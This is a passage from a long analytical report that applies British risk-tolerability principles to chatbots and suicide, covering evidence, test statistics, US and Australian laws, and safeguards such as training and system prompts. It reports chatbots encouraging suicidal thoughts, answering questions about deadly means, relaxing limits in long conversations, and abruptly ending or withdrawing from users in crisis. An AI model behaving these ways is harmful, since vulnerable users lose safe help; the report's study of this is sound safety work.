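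For an average person, an added risk of one in a million, the top of HSE's broadly acceptable band, raises the risk of suicide by about 0.9%. An added risk of 1 in 10,000, HSE's limit, raises it by about 91%. For people already in danger, the same added risks are much smaller percentage increases. If someone's yearly risk without the chatbot is 1 in 200, a 2% rise adds 1 in 10,000 and reaches the limit. A chatbot could therefore have an effect too small for most studies to detect and still impose an intolerable risk on its most vulnerable users.

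*R*(without it) also depends on what the person would have done instead. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. Many users would have had no trained person to talk to. For some of them, the chatbot may reduce the risk, which would make its added risk negative.

### What kinds of evidence could show an effect

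Case reports are the most detailed evidence. A transcript can show that a chatbot missed a disclosure or supplied dangerous information, which helps to identify a hazard, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. In Sophie Rottenberg's case, NPR reports that she had trouble sleeping, was anxious about finding work and had begun to speak of depression. Any of these could have contributed to her death with or without the chatbot.

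A cohort study compares people who use chatbots with people who do not, over months or years. Its main difficulty is that distress may lead people to use a chatbot. The longitudinal research mentioned earlier, in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, suggests that this happens. Researchers can adjust for earlier illness, or compare a person's chatbot use in the days before a suicide attempt with their use some weeks earlier. The second method removes differences between people, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of an already worsening crisis that led the person to use it more.

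Many studies measure milder outcomes because these are more common. JAMA Network's *Generative AI use and depressive symptoms among US adults* is one example. But most people with depressive symptoms never attempt suicide, so even a firm result about symptoms is only indirect evidence about suicide risk. Surveys of users also cannot reach anyone who has died, and people in crisis may be less likely to finish them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young people on how helpful they found a chatbot's mental health advice and whether they told anyone they had used it. According to AJMC, 1,009 of the 1,727 people invited completed the survey.

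A randomised trial assigns chatbot use by chance, which deals with the problem that people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. But to detect a 10% rise from 11 deaths per 100,000, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, a trial would need about 15 million people in each group for a year. Detecting a doubling would still require more than 200,000 in each. Trials among people at high risk could be much smaller, but ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse.

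Existing trials are far too small to measure effects on suicide. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either a purpose-built therapy chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. This is good evidence that a carefully designed system can help, but it doesn't apply to a companion app built to keep people talking.

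In another 2025 trial, by Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend. The result about heavy use is therefore a correlation. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also could not show what happens to people who use no chatbot.

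In a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, Maples and colleagues found that 3% said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study included only existing users, and people whom the app had harmed may already have stopped using it. The 3% should be read alongside the survey described earlier, in which 13.0% of American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Both findings rely on memory and neither has a comparison group, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless.

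Providers' own logs cover far more people than any trial, but they usually don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic found that users' messages typically became more positive during conversations in which they sought advice, support or companionship. That is mildly reassuring, though someone can sound calmer at the end of a chat and still be in danger that night. OpenAI reported, according to 凤凰网, that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Without a similar group who saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

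Providers and researchers could get better evidence. A provider could ask users for permission to link their logs to hospital and death records. It could also introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first and compare the two halves, as software companies routinely do with other features. Researchers could look for changes in hospital admissions when a country restricts a product or a provider withdraws a model, though other things might change at the same time. Until they have that evidence, an assessor has to use a range for the added risk, including a value below zero, and check whether the decision about a safeguard changes within that range.

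### Why lawsuits cannot give a rate

Many people will have talked to a chatbot shortly before taking their own lives, whatever part it played. Dividing the number of lawsuits that blame a chatbot for a death by the number of users therefore does not show how much risk the chatbot adds. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the rate for England and Wales, there would be about 88,000 deaths a year, or 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The real figure will differ, since the users come from many countries and are not a random sample, but it will still be large.

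A lawsuit also requires relatives to find the conversations, suspect a connection, and get a lawyer to take the case and a court to hear it. After a well-publicised case, more families will know to look, so the number of lawsuits can rise while the risk stays the same. That number could be higher or lower than the number of deaths a chatbot caused, because some allegations may be wrong and many families never see the conversations. Lawsuits can make transcripts public, and an assessor should read those for hazards that the provider's tests have missed.

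### What a test without failures leaves open

Because deaths are so hard to attribute, providers rely on running simulated conversations and counting the failures in the chatbot's replies. These tests can find common failures quickly. Liao and colleagues found serious faults in 71% of just 240 companion-app conversations about suicide plans. If the conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. A small test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of how often the chatbot fails.

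Suppose that a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations with people in danger, and that the tests are independent and representative. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, and for small *p* it is very close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate had one such conversation a week, that rate would mean 1,200 failures a week, or more than 60,000 a year. A single failure would rarely lead to a death, and the true rate could be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%.

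For comparison, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a suicide benchmark of 300 role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. OpenAI used just over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, and Liao and colleagues held 160 conversations with each product. The table shows what a perfect score on a test of each size could establish.

| Test | Conversations | 95% upper bound with no failures | Failures a week still possible among 1.2 million conversations |
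|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, for one product | 160 | 1.9% | 22,500 |
| Mpathic's benchmark | 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| OpenAI's self-harm set | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,600 |
| A test of 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| A test that could limit failures to one a week | 3.6 million | 0.00008% | 1 |

Larger tests reduce uncertainty about failures only slowly. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT did not pass them all, but even if it had, and every prompt had been about self-harm, up to 900 failures a week would still have been possible.

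Repeating the same questions gives little information about how a model would answer other questions. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to each of four models 100 times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. Those runs measure the answers to the 30 questions precisely, but as a sample of everything people might ask, they are closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. With 30 independent tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The results did cluster by question. On the six questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a direct answer 13.67% of the time on average. Nearly all of those answers came from one question, which it answered directly in 81% of runs, so a test without that question would have missed the fault.

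The formula also works only if tests resemble real use, and they seldom do. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A rate from such a set is probably too high for the average conversation. But short role plays may miss failures that develop slowly. An assessor therefore should not make a forecast by multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the number of users in danger.

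Checking real conversations avoids some of this. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, from users who had agreed to share them. A language model read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations it had flagged but Ash's own risk classifier had missed. They found three mentions of self-injury without suicidal intent where the user received no crisis resources. They found no such failure in cases of suicide risk. Ash's underlying model had failed far more often when tested without the classifier.

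The failure rate depends on the denominator. Three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, but most of those had nothing to do with self-harm. They are 0.38% of the conversations that the language model flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on that second rate is about 1%. The study reports its figure as a lower bound on real failures, since no psychologist read the conversations that both systems missed. It also counted a failure only when no crisis resources appeared, so a harmful reply below a helpline banner would not have counted. Four of the study's six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Even so, a provider that repeated this kind of audit on a larger scale, with outside reviewers and a random sample of unflagged conversations, would learn more about its failure rate than it could from another benchmark.

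### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

The test needs two measures of risk, and a provider that uses the wrong one can reach the wrong answer even if its figures are correct. Individual risk is the added chance that a particular kind of user will die in a year. Total risk is the expected number of deaths across all users. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million British users, 15,000 of whom are in danger during the year. It adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of death for each of those 15,000 and has no effect on anyone else.

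| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added risk to each user in danger | 2 in 10,000 a year |
| Expected additional deaths | 3 a year |
| Added risk averaged over all users | 0.3 in a million a year |

The assessor should use the individual risk to the most exposed group to decide which tolerability band applies. Here that risk is twice HSE's limit for the public, although the average over all users would fall in the broadly acceptable band. Similarly, OpenAI's figures put teenagers' average use at under 15 minutes a day, but that average doesn't describe the small share who talk for more than three hours without a break. One of HSE's "hypothetical persons" should represent them. The group should exist among the users and be large enough to describe, because using a single imagined person with every possible vulnerability would make almost any product intolerable.

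A safeguard's cost usually falls on the whole service, so the assessor should weigh it against how much the safeguard would reduce the total added risk. In the example, the provider would compare the cost of a measure that halved the added risk with the 1.5 deaths a year it would prevent on average. Individual risk matters again at the next step, because it affects how much disproportion counts as gross. The assessor should also check the total on its own, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users.

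If a smaller rival had 100,000 users and the same proportion in danger, 150 people would each face the same added risk of 2 in 10,000. The expected total would be 0.03 deaths a year, or about one every 33 years. A safeguard with a fixed cost would prevent a hundredth as many deaths as at the larger company, so its cost might well be grossly disproportionate. But the risk to those 150 people would still be above HSE's limit, so the rival would have to reduce it some other way or stop offering them the chatbot.

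Any suicides a chatbot prevents do not cancel out the risk it adds for other users. If it both helps and harms the same person, the assessor should count both effects when estimating that person's added risk. Even a chatbot that saves more people than it harms could lack a cheap precaution that would save a few more. The protective effect matters most when a safeguard would reduce it, as ending the conversation can. The assessor should then subtract the deaths expected from that reduction from the deaths the safeguard is expected to prevent.

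## Find the good practice that sets the minimum

Good practice is the minimum whatever the estimated risk, so an assessor who can estimate a chatbot's added risk only within a wide range can still settle part of the question. Several governments and expert bodies have published requirements or advice about chatbots and self-harm. No British regulator appears to have recognised any of it as satisfying the reasonably practicable test, so the assessor has to judge how much weight to give each publication.

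### How HSE recognises good practice

A standard becomes good practice only when HSE recognises it as satisfying the law, whoever wrote it. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, lists the usual sources. These include HSE's Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special status in court. HSE may also recognise its other guidance, guidance from government departments, technical standards, and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and established across an industry.

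HSE usually decides what counts as good practice by seeking consensus among employers, trade associations, unions and suppliers. The resulting standard includes a judgement about how much sacrifice the risk justifies, and HSE may accept it in place of some or all of the duty-holder's own weighing of risk against sacrifice. A duty-holder who does something different has to show that its measures are at least as effective. For example, if the recognised standard were to display a helpline number, a provider could connect users to its own counsellors instead, but it would need evidence that users were at least as safe, including overnight when every counsellor was busy.

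HSE also warns its staff not to treat the practice of a few leading firms as the legal minimum. Some firms exceed good practice to meet their own social goals or because they have agreed extra controls with their employees. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and a firm may return from its own higher standard to the accepted one. A small provider is therefore not in breach merely because it lacks a safeguard that OpenAI has. But OpenAI's use of the safeguard shows that it is feasible, so the small provider should consider it as a possible further measure. A provider that wants to withdraw one of its own safeguards has no accepted standard to return to, so it would have to justify the withdrawal on the merits.

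Before recognising a standard, HSE checks that it takes account of the risks, the costs and what is technically feasible. The standard should also favour removing a hazard or controlling it at source over procedures and protective equipment. Training a model not to endorse a user's hopelessness controls the hazard at source. Displaying a helpline number is more like providing protective equipment, because it leaves the hazard in place and relies on the person in danger to use it. Almost everyone recommends displaying a number, but a standard that consisted of little else would be weak by HSE's criteria.

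Good practice changes with technology, cost and knowledge of the hazard. HSE expects a new installation to meet current good practice, while an older one needs upgrading only so far as is reasonably practicable. A provider that replaces its model every few months will usually be in the same position as someone building a new installation. HSE's guidance is old. HSE (2025) announced a review of the inspectors' guidelines but does not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

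### What California requires

California has the most detailed law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets operators offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, operators must also report their protocols and number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a breach can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

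The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted products marketed as companions with general-use models such as ChatGPT. However, the lawyers Eichen and Leong think the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots too (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

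SB 243 cites no research showing that its protocol reduces self-harm, and its wording may discourage a useful response. Operators must report their protocols for prohibiting a chatbot "response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious operator could read that as a reason to end the discussion as soon as suicide comes up. The law also provides no independent check, although an earlier version would have required regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

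In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 1119, for users under 18. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties start in July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" those risks. An operator that tests the chatbot only against public benchmarks must explain why it did no other tests.

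Adam's Law covers hazards such as dependence on a chatbot and the loss of human help, which British regulations on illegal content would barely touch. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or discouraging the child from raising a safety concern with an appropriate adult. The law also sets default limits on time and memory.

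California's statute requires chatbot operators to respond to a "credible and imminent" threat of self-harm by either notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. In the news article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) made this duty sound stricter by reporting that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

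Adam's Law also brings back independent audits. The first are due by January 2029, but operators with less than $500m in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companion start-ups, whose products may be among the most dangerous. When SB 1119 takes effect in January 2027, it repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, including a break reminder every three hours. Their replacements start six months later. The suicide protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

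### New York and Australia

New York's law is simpler and took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, published by Public.Law, operators of AI companions must have a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The section focuses on what the user says and, unlike California's law, does not expressly require the operator to prevent harmful replies, although encouraging suicidal ideation could hardly count as "addressing" it.

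Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers them if they provide appropriate safeguards for the community. Codes that took effect in March 2026 cover companion chatbots. Broadly, providers must keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where the risk is high enough. Penalties can reach A$49.5m. This resembles HSE's search for consensus, since companies write the first draft and a regulator decides whether it is adequate. But the Commissioner can register a code without proof that its measures prevent self-harm, and these codes do little for an adult in crisis.

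These laws affect the cost side of a British assessment, although they are not good practice in Britain merely because they bind providers elsewhere. HSE starts weighing cost against risk from the duty-holder's current situation. A provider that already runs a crisis protocol for Californians has paid for most of the engineering, and extending it to British users might need little more than local helplines and some further testing. The provider would struggle to show that this extra cost was grossly disproportionate.

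### Guidance without legal force

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with 145 partners from industry, universities and civil society, has gone furthest in trying to build a shared standard. In March 2026 it held a two-day workshop on suicide and self-injury, hosted by OpenAI, for more than 50 people, including clinicians, AI company staff and people with experience of suicidal crisis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), the background paper for the workshop, compared the published policies of six AI companies as they stood in February. All except the Chinese company DeepSeek had some policy for responding to language about self-harm, and most directed users to crisis services.

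The companies differed on what to do next. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy and offer "grounding" exercises, which direct a person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper.

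Clinical opinion mostly favours staying in the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study of chatbots for which four licensed mental health professionals listed five things a chatbot should do: acknowledge the risk explicitly, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource and invite them to keep talking. A refusal with a phone number omits at least the last of these. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that abandoning a user in a crisis may itself be harmful.

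They also describe the "warm handoff", in which a professional personally connects a patient to the next level of care. Research in clinics found that this worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but nobody yet knows whether a chatbot can make such a handoff.

Partnership on AI's work has no legal force and is not yet a standard. Its report *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June, describes what companies do, and detailed guidance was still to come when Saltz and Leibowicz wrote. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria, and they made a shared benchmark a priority. If the guidance appears, HSE or Ofcom could consider recognising it, but its scope would be a problem. The project concentrates on general-purpose chatbots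 used in English, whereas companion apps produced the most harmful replies in the Singapore experiment by Liao and colleagues.

Samaritans, the British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, is more concerned with companion apps. Its policy paper *AI Chatbots* (February 2026) calls on the government to bring every chatbot within the Online Safety Act and on Ofcom to publish dedicated guidance. The paper would bar under-18s from using emotionally responsive companions. For adults, it would allow a chatbot to simulate a relationship only to help the user practise specific skills, such as communication, and not to provide friendship, romance or therapy.

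Most companion apps could not operate in their present form under those limits, and neither California nor New York has gone as far. Samaritans supports its position with surveys, published research and the views of a panel of people with experience of suicide or self-harm. The panel is useful for finding hazards, and its members valued chatbots for being private and available at any hour. But the paper cites no study that compares adults who have a simulated friend with similar adults who have lost one. It also warns that suddenly removing a chatbot could harm users who have become attached to it, and an assessor should count that harm against a ban.

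In its paper, the charity calls on ministers and Ofcom to act more than it tells providers what to do. Its separate guidelines for online platforms and its advisory service, which has already advised companies on chatbots, are closer to what HSE means by good practice. Neither has legal force unless a regulator adopts it.

### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

California requires evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation but does not define what counts as evidence-based. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, Sarah Hanson asks how a provider could comply. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method of predicting self-harm outside strict clinical settings. Connecticut's law refers to "clinical best practices and expertise", which Hanson thinks may be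 no clearer than California's wording. Nearly a dozen states have passed laws requiring chatbots to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to help, but none specifies when a conversation should end.

The tools with the best evidence are designed for settings where a clinician is present. Saltz and Leibowicz single out the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about a person's suicidal thoughts, plans and past behaviour. Clinicians combine the answers with what they know of the patient. Past attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

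A provider could have its chatbot ask the scale's questions, or it could train a risk classifier to infer the answers from ordinary conversation. Evidence from clinics gives some support for asking, though people may answer a machine differently. It gives very little support for inferring, because the classifier never asks the user the questions. Asking also carries a legal risk in California, where Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, unless the product is a regulated medical device. Screening isn't the same as diagnosis, but a cautious provider might avoid asking so that it doesn't have to defend that distinction in court.

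Even good clinical assessment predicts deaths poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A tool that correctly identified all hundred would still not show which three or four would die. California's requirement is more modest because it concerns suicidal ideation, which a person may express in words.

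A sensible reading is that the provider should test its detector on real conversations from people like its own users, labelled by clinicians, and publish the detector's sensitivity and specificity. It should report separate figures for passive suicidal ideation. In one test that Hanson describes, a user wondered about death without mentioning a method or a time, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources.

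California will collect the number of referrals, but that number cannot replace those figures. Suppose two providers each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year and a million who do not, and each provider refers every flagged user once.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Mistaken referrals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
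| Referrals reported to the state | 19,000 | 4,000 |
| Users in danger whom the detector missed | 1,000 | 7,000 |

Provider B missed seven times as many people as Provider A, but it would look safer to anyone who saw only the totals because it reports far fewer crises. Provider A, however, sent a helpline message to 10,000 people who had not expressed suicidal thoughts.

Better detection also requires more monitoring. Hanson points out that a conclusion about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under the privacy laws of Washington and Connecticut. British data protection law also gives health information special protection. People who fear exposure may say less, which would make them harder to help.

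### Where the sources agree and differ

The table covers the American and Australian laws, the companies' published policies and the two bodies without legal powers. Practices in the first group have broad support, but no British regulator has recognised any of them in HSE's sense. Practices in the last group have no backing from any regulator or law above.

| Practice | Position |
|---|---|
| **Broad agreement** | |
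| Refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | California and New York require it. Most large AI companies do it |
| Detect explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts | New York requires it, and California's referral duty depends on it |
| Prevent replies that encourage self-harm | California requires a protocol. Australia's codes protect children. Samaritans lists such replies among the main risks |
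| **Disagreement** | |
| Continue the conversation after a referral | OpenAI's policy favoured it and Google's did not. Saltz and Leibowicz warn against abandoning the user |
| Let under-18s use companion chatbots | California allows it with limits. Samaritans would bar emotionally responsive companions |
| Simulate friendship with adults | California and New York allow it. Samaritans would not |
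| Standard for detection or response | "Evidence-based methods" in California, "reasonable efforts" in New York, "clinical best practices" in Connecticut |
| **No regulator's endorsement** | |
| Stay with the user until a human helper takes over | Workshop participants called the handoff a largely unsolved design problem. California's direct link to a crisis line is a partial version |
| Offer grounding exercises | OpenAI's own choice |
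| Reach a set score on a shared self-harm benchmark | Workshop participants wanted a shared benchmark, but no regulator has set a pass mark |

### When good practice runs out

The reasonably practicable test demands just as much when there is little recognised good practice. The provider loses the easiest way to show that it has done enough, and it still has to look for measures beyond whatever good practice exists.

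Where an accident could harm many people at once, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that failure is unlikely. Deaths linked to a chatbot would usually occur one at a time, but a faulty update can reach every user on the same day, so there is a case for similar caution. A provider should not be able to dismiss a sound precaution just by citing a low failure rate from a small test.

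For example, suppose the lonely man described earlier, whose companion app tells him every evening that it has missed him, developed passive suicidal ideation. Under the practices with broad agreement, the app would give him a helpline number if he said outright that he wanted to die, and would never encourage him to act on that wish. Those practices don't settle whether the app should also give him the number after a vaguer remark, keep talking to him afterwards, or stop saying that it misses him. The assessor has to judge each of those changes from first principles, by estimating how much it would reduce the risk to people like him and weighing that against its cost and any comfort or human contact it might take away.

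## Judge the safeguards that work inside a conversation

A provider has six main ways to affect a conversation as it happens. It can train the model to respond better, withhold dangerous information, run a risk classifier, refer the user to a crisis service, hand the user to another model, or end the conversation. These safeguards overlap, so an assessor should estimate how much each would add to the others in place. A classifier may add a great deal if it catches risks the model misses, but it adds little if it misses the same ones. The model's own replies come first because HSE prefers controlling a hazard at source.

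### Training the model to respond well

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, then train it further on how to behave. In the second stage, people or other models grade its replies against a written policy, and training makes replies like the highly graded ones more likely. A provider that rents a model may not be able to retrain it, but it can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Training is expensive but doesn't add to the cost of each conversation. A system prompt might take a few days to write and test, and it adds a little computing to every reply.

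OpenAI's comparison of October 2025 is the best-known evidence that training helps. The Decoder reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 77% for the previous version. The size of the improvement varied on other tests. For self-harm intent, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores of 87.4% for the August version and 93.3% for the October one, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* gives both versions 89.3%. The second card still puts the October version ahead on requests for instructions (94.3% against 85.8%). OpenAI chose the conversations and defined a good reply, and changes to either can apparently move a score by several points.

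OpenAI has since replaced those models. More recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, which describes how the company tested the new model. Anthropic first tested single messages in seven languages. It then had another Claude model play users whose character and tactics Anthropic's policy experts had specified. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests with and without the system prompt of its app, claude.ai.

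| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |

In whole conversations, the system prompt made far more difference than the choice of model. Without the prompt, the margins of error were 9 to 14 percentage points, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Because the test was so small, a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of several per cent.

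A company that builds a companion app on Fable 5.1 doesn't get claude.ai's prompt. Unless it writes its own or adds other safeguards, the figure for its users is closer to 60% than to 94%. A prompt is easy to add and has a large measured effect, so leaving it out would be almost impossible to defend.

Good scores for one version do not guarantee good scores for the next. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai prompt. Current models include Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A provider that builds on any of these should read that model's system card, then test the exact version with the provider's own prompt before switching users over.

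Training can also reduce replies that encourage dependence. On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, the October 2025 update raised the score from 50.7% to 97.6%. A provider could therefore probably train a companion app to stop telling a lonely man every evening that it has missed him. It is unclear how much that would reduce his risk, because the test measured only the replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

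### Why long conversations are harder

The models in the table handled about 99% of single messages safely but failed in 31% to 42% of whole conversations without the prompt. A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply were safe 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 20 replies in a row were all safe would be

0.993^20 ≈ 0.87

It would take about 73 replies for that chance to fall to 60%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic grades single messages and conversations by different standards, and its simulated users were trying to get the model to respond badly. Still, having more chances to fail is probably not the whole explanation.

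A language model writes each reply by continuing the text so far, which includes its own earlier replies. If it has spent forty messages agreeing with a man that nobody understands him, it is likely to agree again. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows longer. A year later, Anthropic's reviewers saw a related fault in several kinds of harmful conversation, where the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended.

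The danger may also be spread over several messages, none of which is alarming alone. A user might mention losing a job, later mention giving away a pet, and then ask a practical question that would be harmless from anyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains over the previous model on all its tests built from such conversations. OpenAI also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. A user who discloses something in one conversation and asks the practical question days later in another may need that protection, but it requires the provider to keep sensitive information about the user.

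Long conversations can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one message at a time. The clinicians marked 829 replies for the five elements that Saltz and Leibowicz list, from recognising the risk to inviting the person to keep talking.

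The model almost always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support, but it invited the client to continue in only 14% of replies. By the seventh message, when the client had disclosed seven reasons for concern, the model was more likely to acknowledge the risk than at the start but only about a sixth as likely to invite the client to continue.

Because every message added a risk factor, the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of disclosure. The clinician who wrote each message was also the only person to rate the reply. Judd and colleagues tested a single open model from 2025, so the rates may not apply to any current product. But a test that counts only harmful content would have missed this withdrawal, so an assessor should ask for measures of both.

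Multi-turn scores are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic keeps revising its tests and warns that scores shift when it does. In late 2025, it reported that three older Claude models responded appropriately in 86%, 78% and 56% of multi-turn self-harm scenarios. The gap between that 86% and the 60% for Fable 5.1 without a prompt may therefore not mean that performance has declined steeply. Anthropic has also tested whether a model can correct a real conversation that has already drifted. Companion apps particularly need that test, because a model update puts the new version into relationships that users began with the old one.

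### Withholding dangerous information

Chatbots usually withhold harmful information mainly because of their training, and a second model may check replies before the user sees them. Deciding what to withhold is difficult because students, nurses and worried relatives also ask about suicide. In 2025, McBain and colleagues tested how well chatbots make this decision. They had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions by how much risk a direct answer would carry, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk ones. For questions between those extremes, the clinicians' rating made little difference to whether a chatbot answered directly.

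Stamatis and colleagues later repeated the test on three versions of GPT-5 and on the mental health chatbot Ash without its separate risk classifier. The table gives the share of direct answers.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
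| Low | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 26.6% |
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |

Most of the high-risk questions are about which means of suicide are deadliest, and all three GPT-5 versions often answered them. Ash never did, but it also gave few direct answers to questions about national statistics or to the low-risk questions, which include one from someone worried about a suicidal friend. That may suit a product for people in distress, whose users can look up statistics elsewhere, but it would be a real loss in a general assistant. A direct answer isn't always a fault. The medium-risk group includes a request for advice from a person with suicidal thoughts, and an indirect reply to that person could be the worse mistake.

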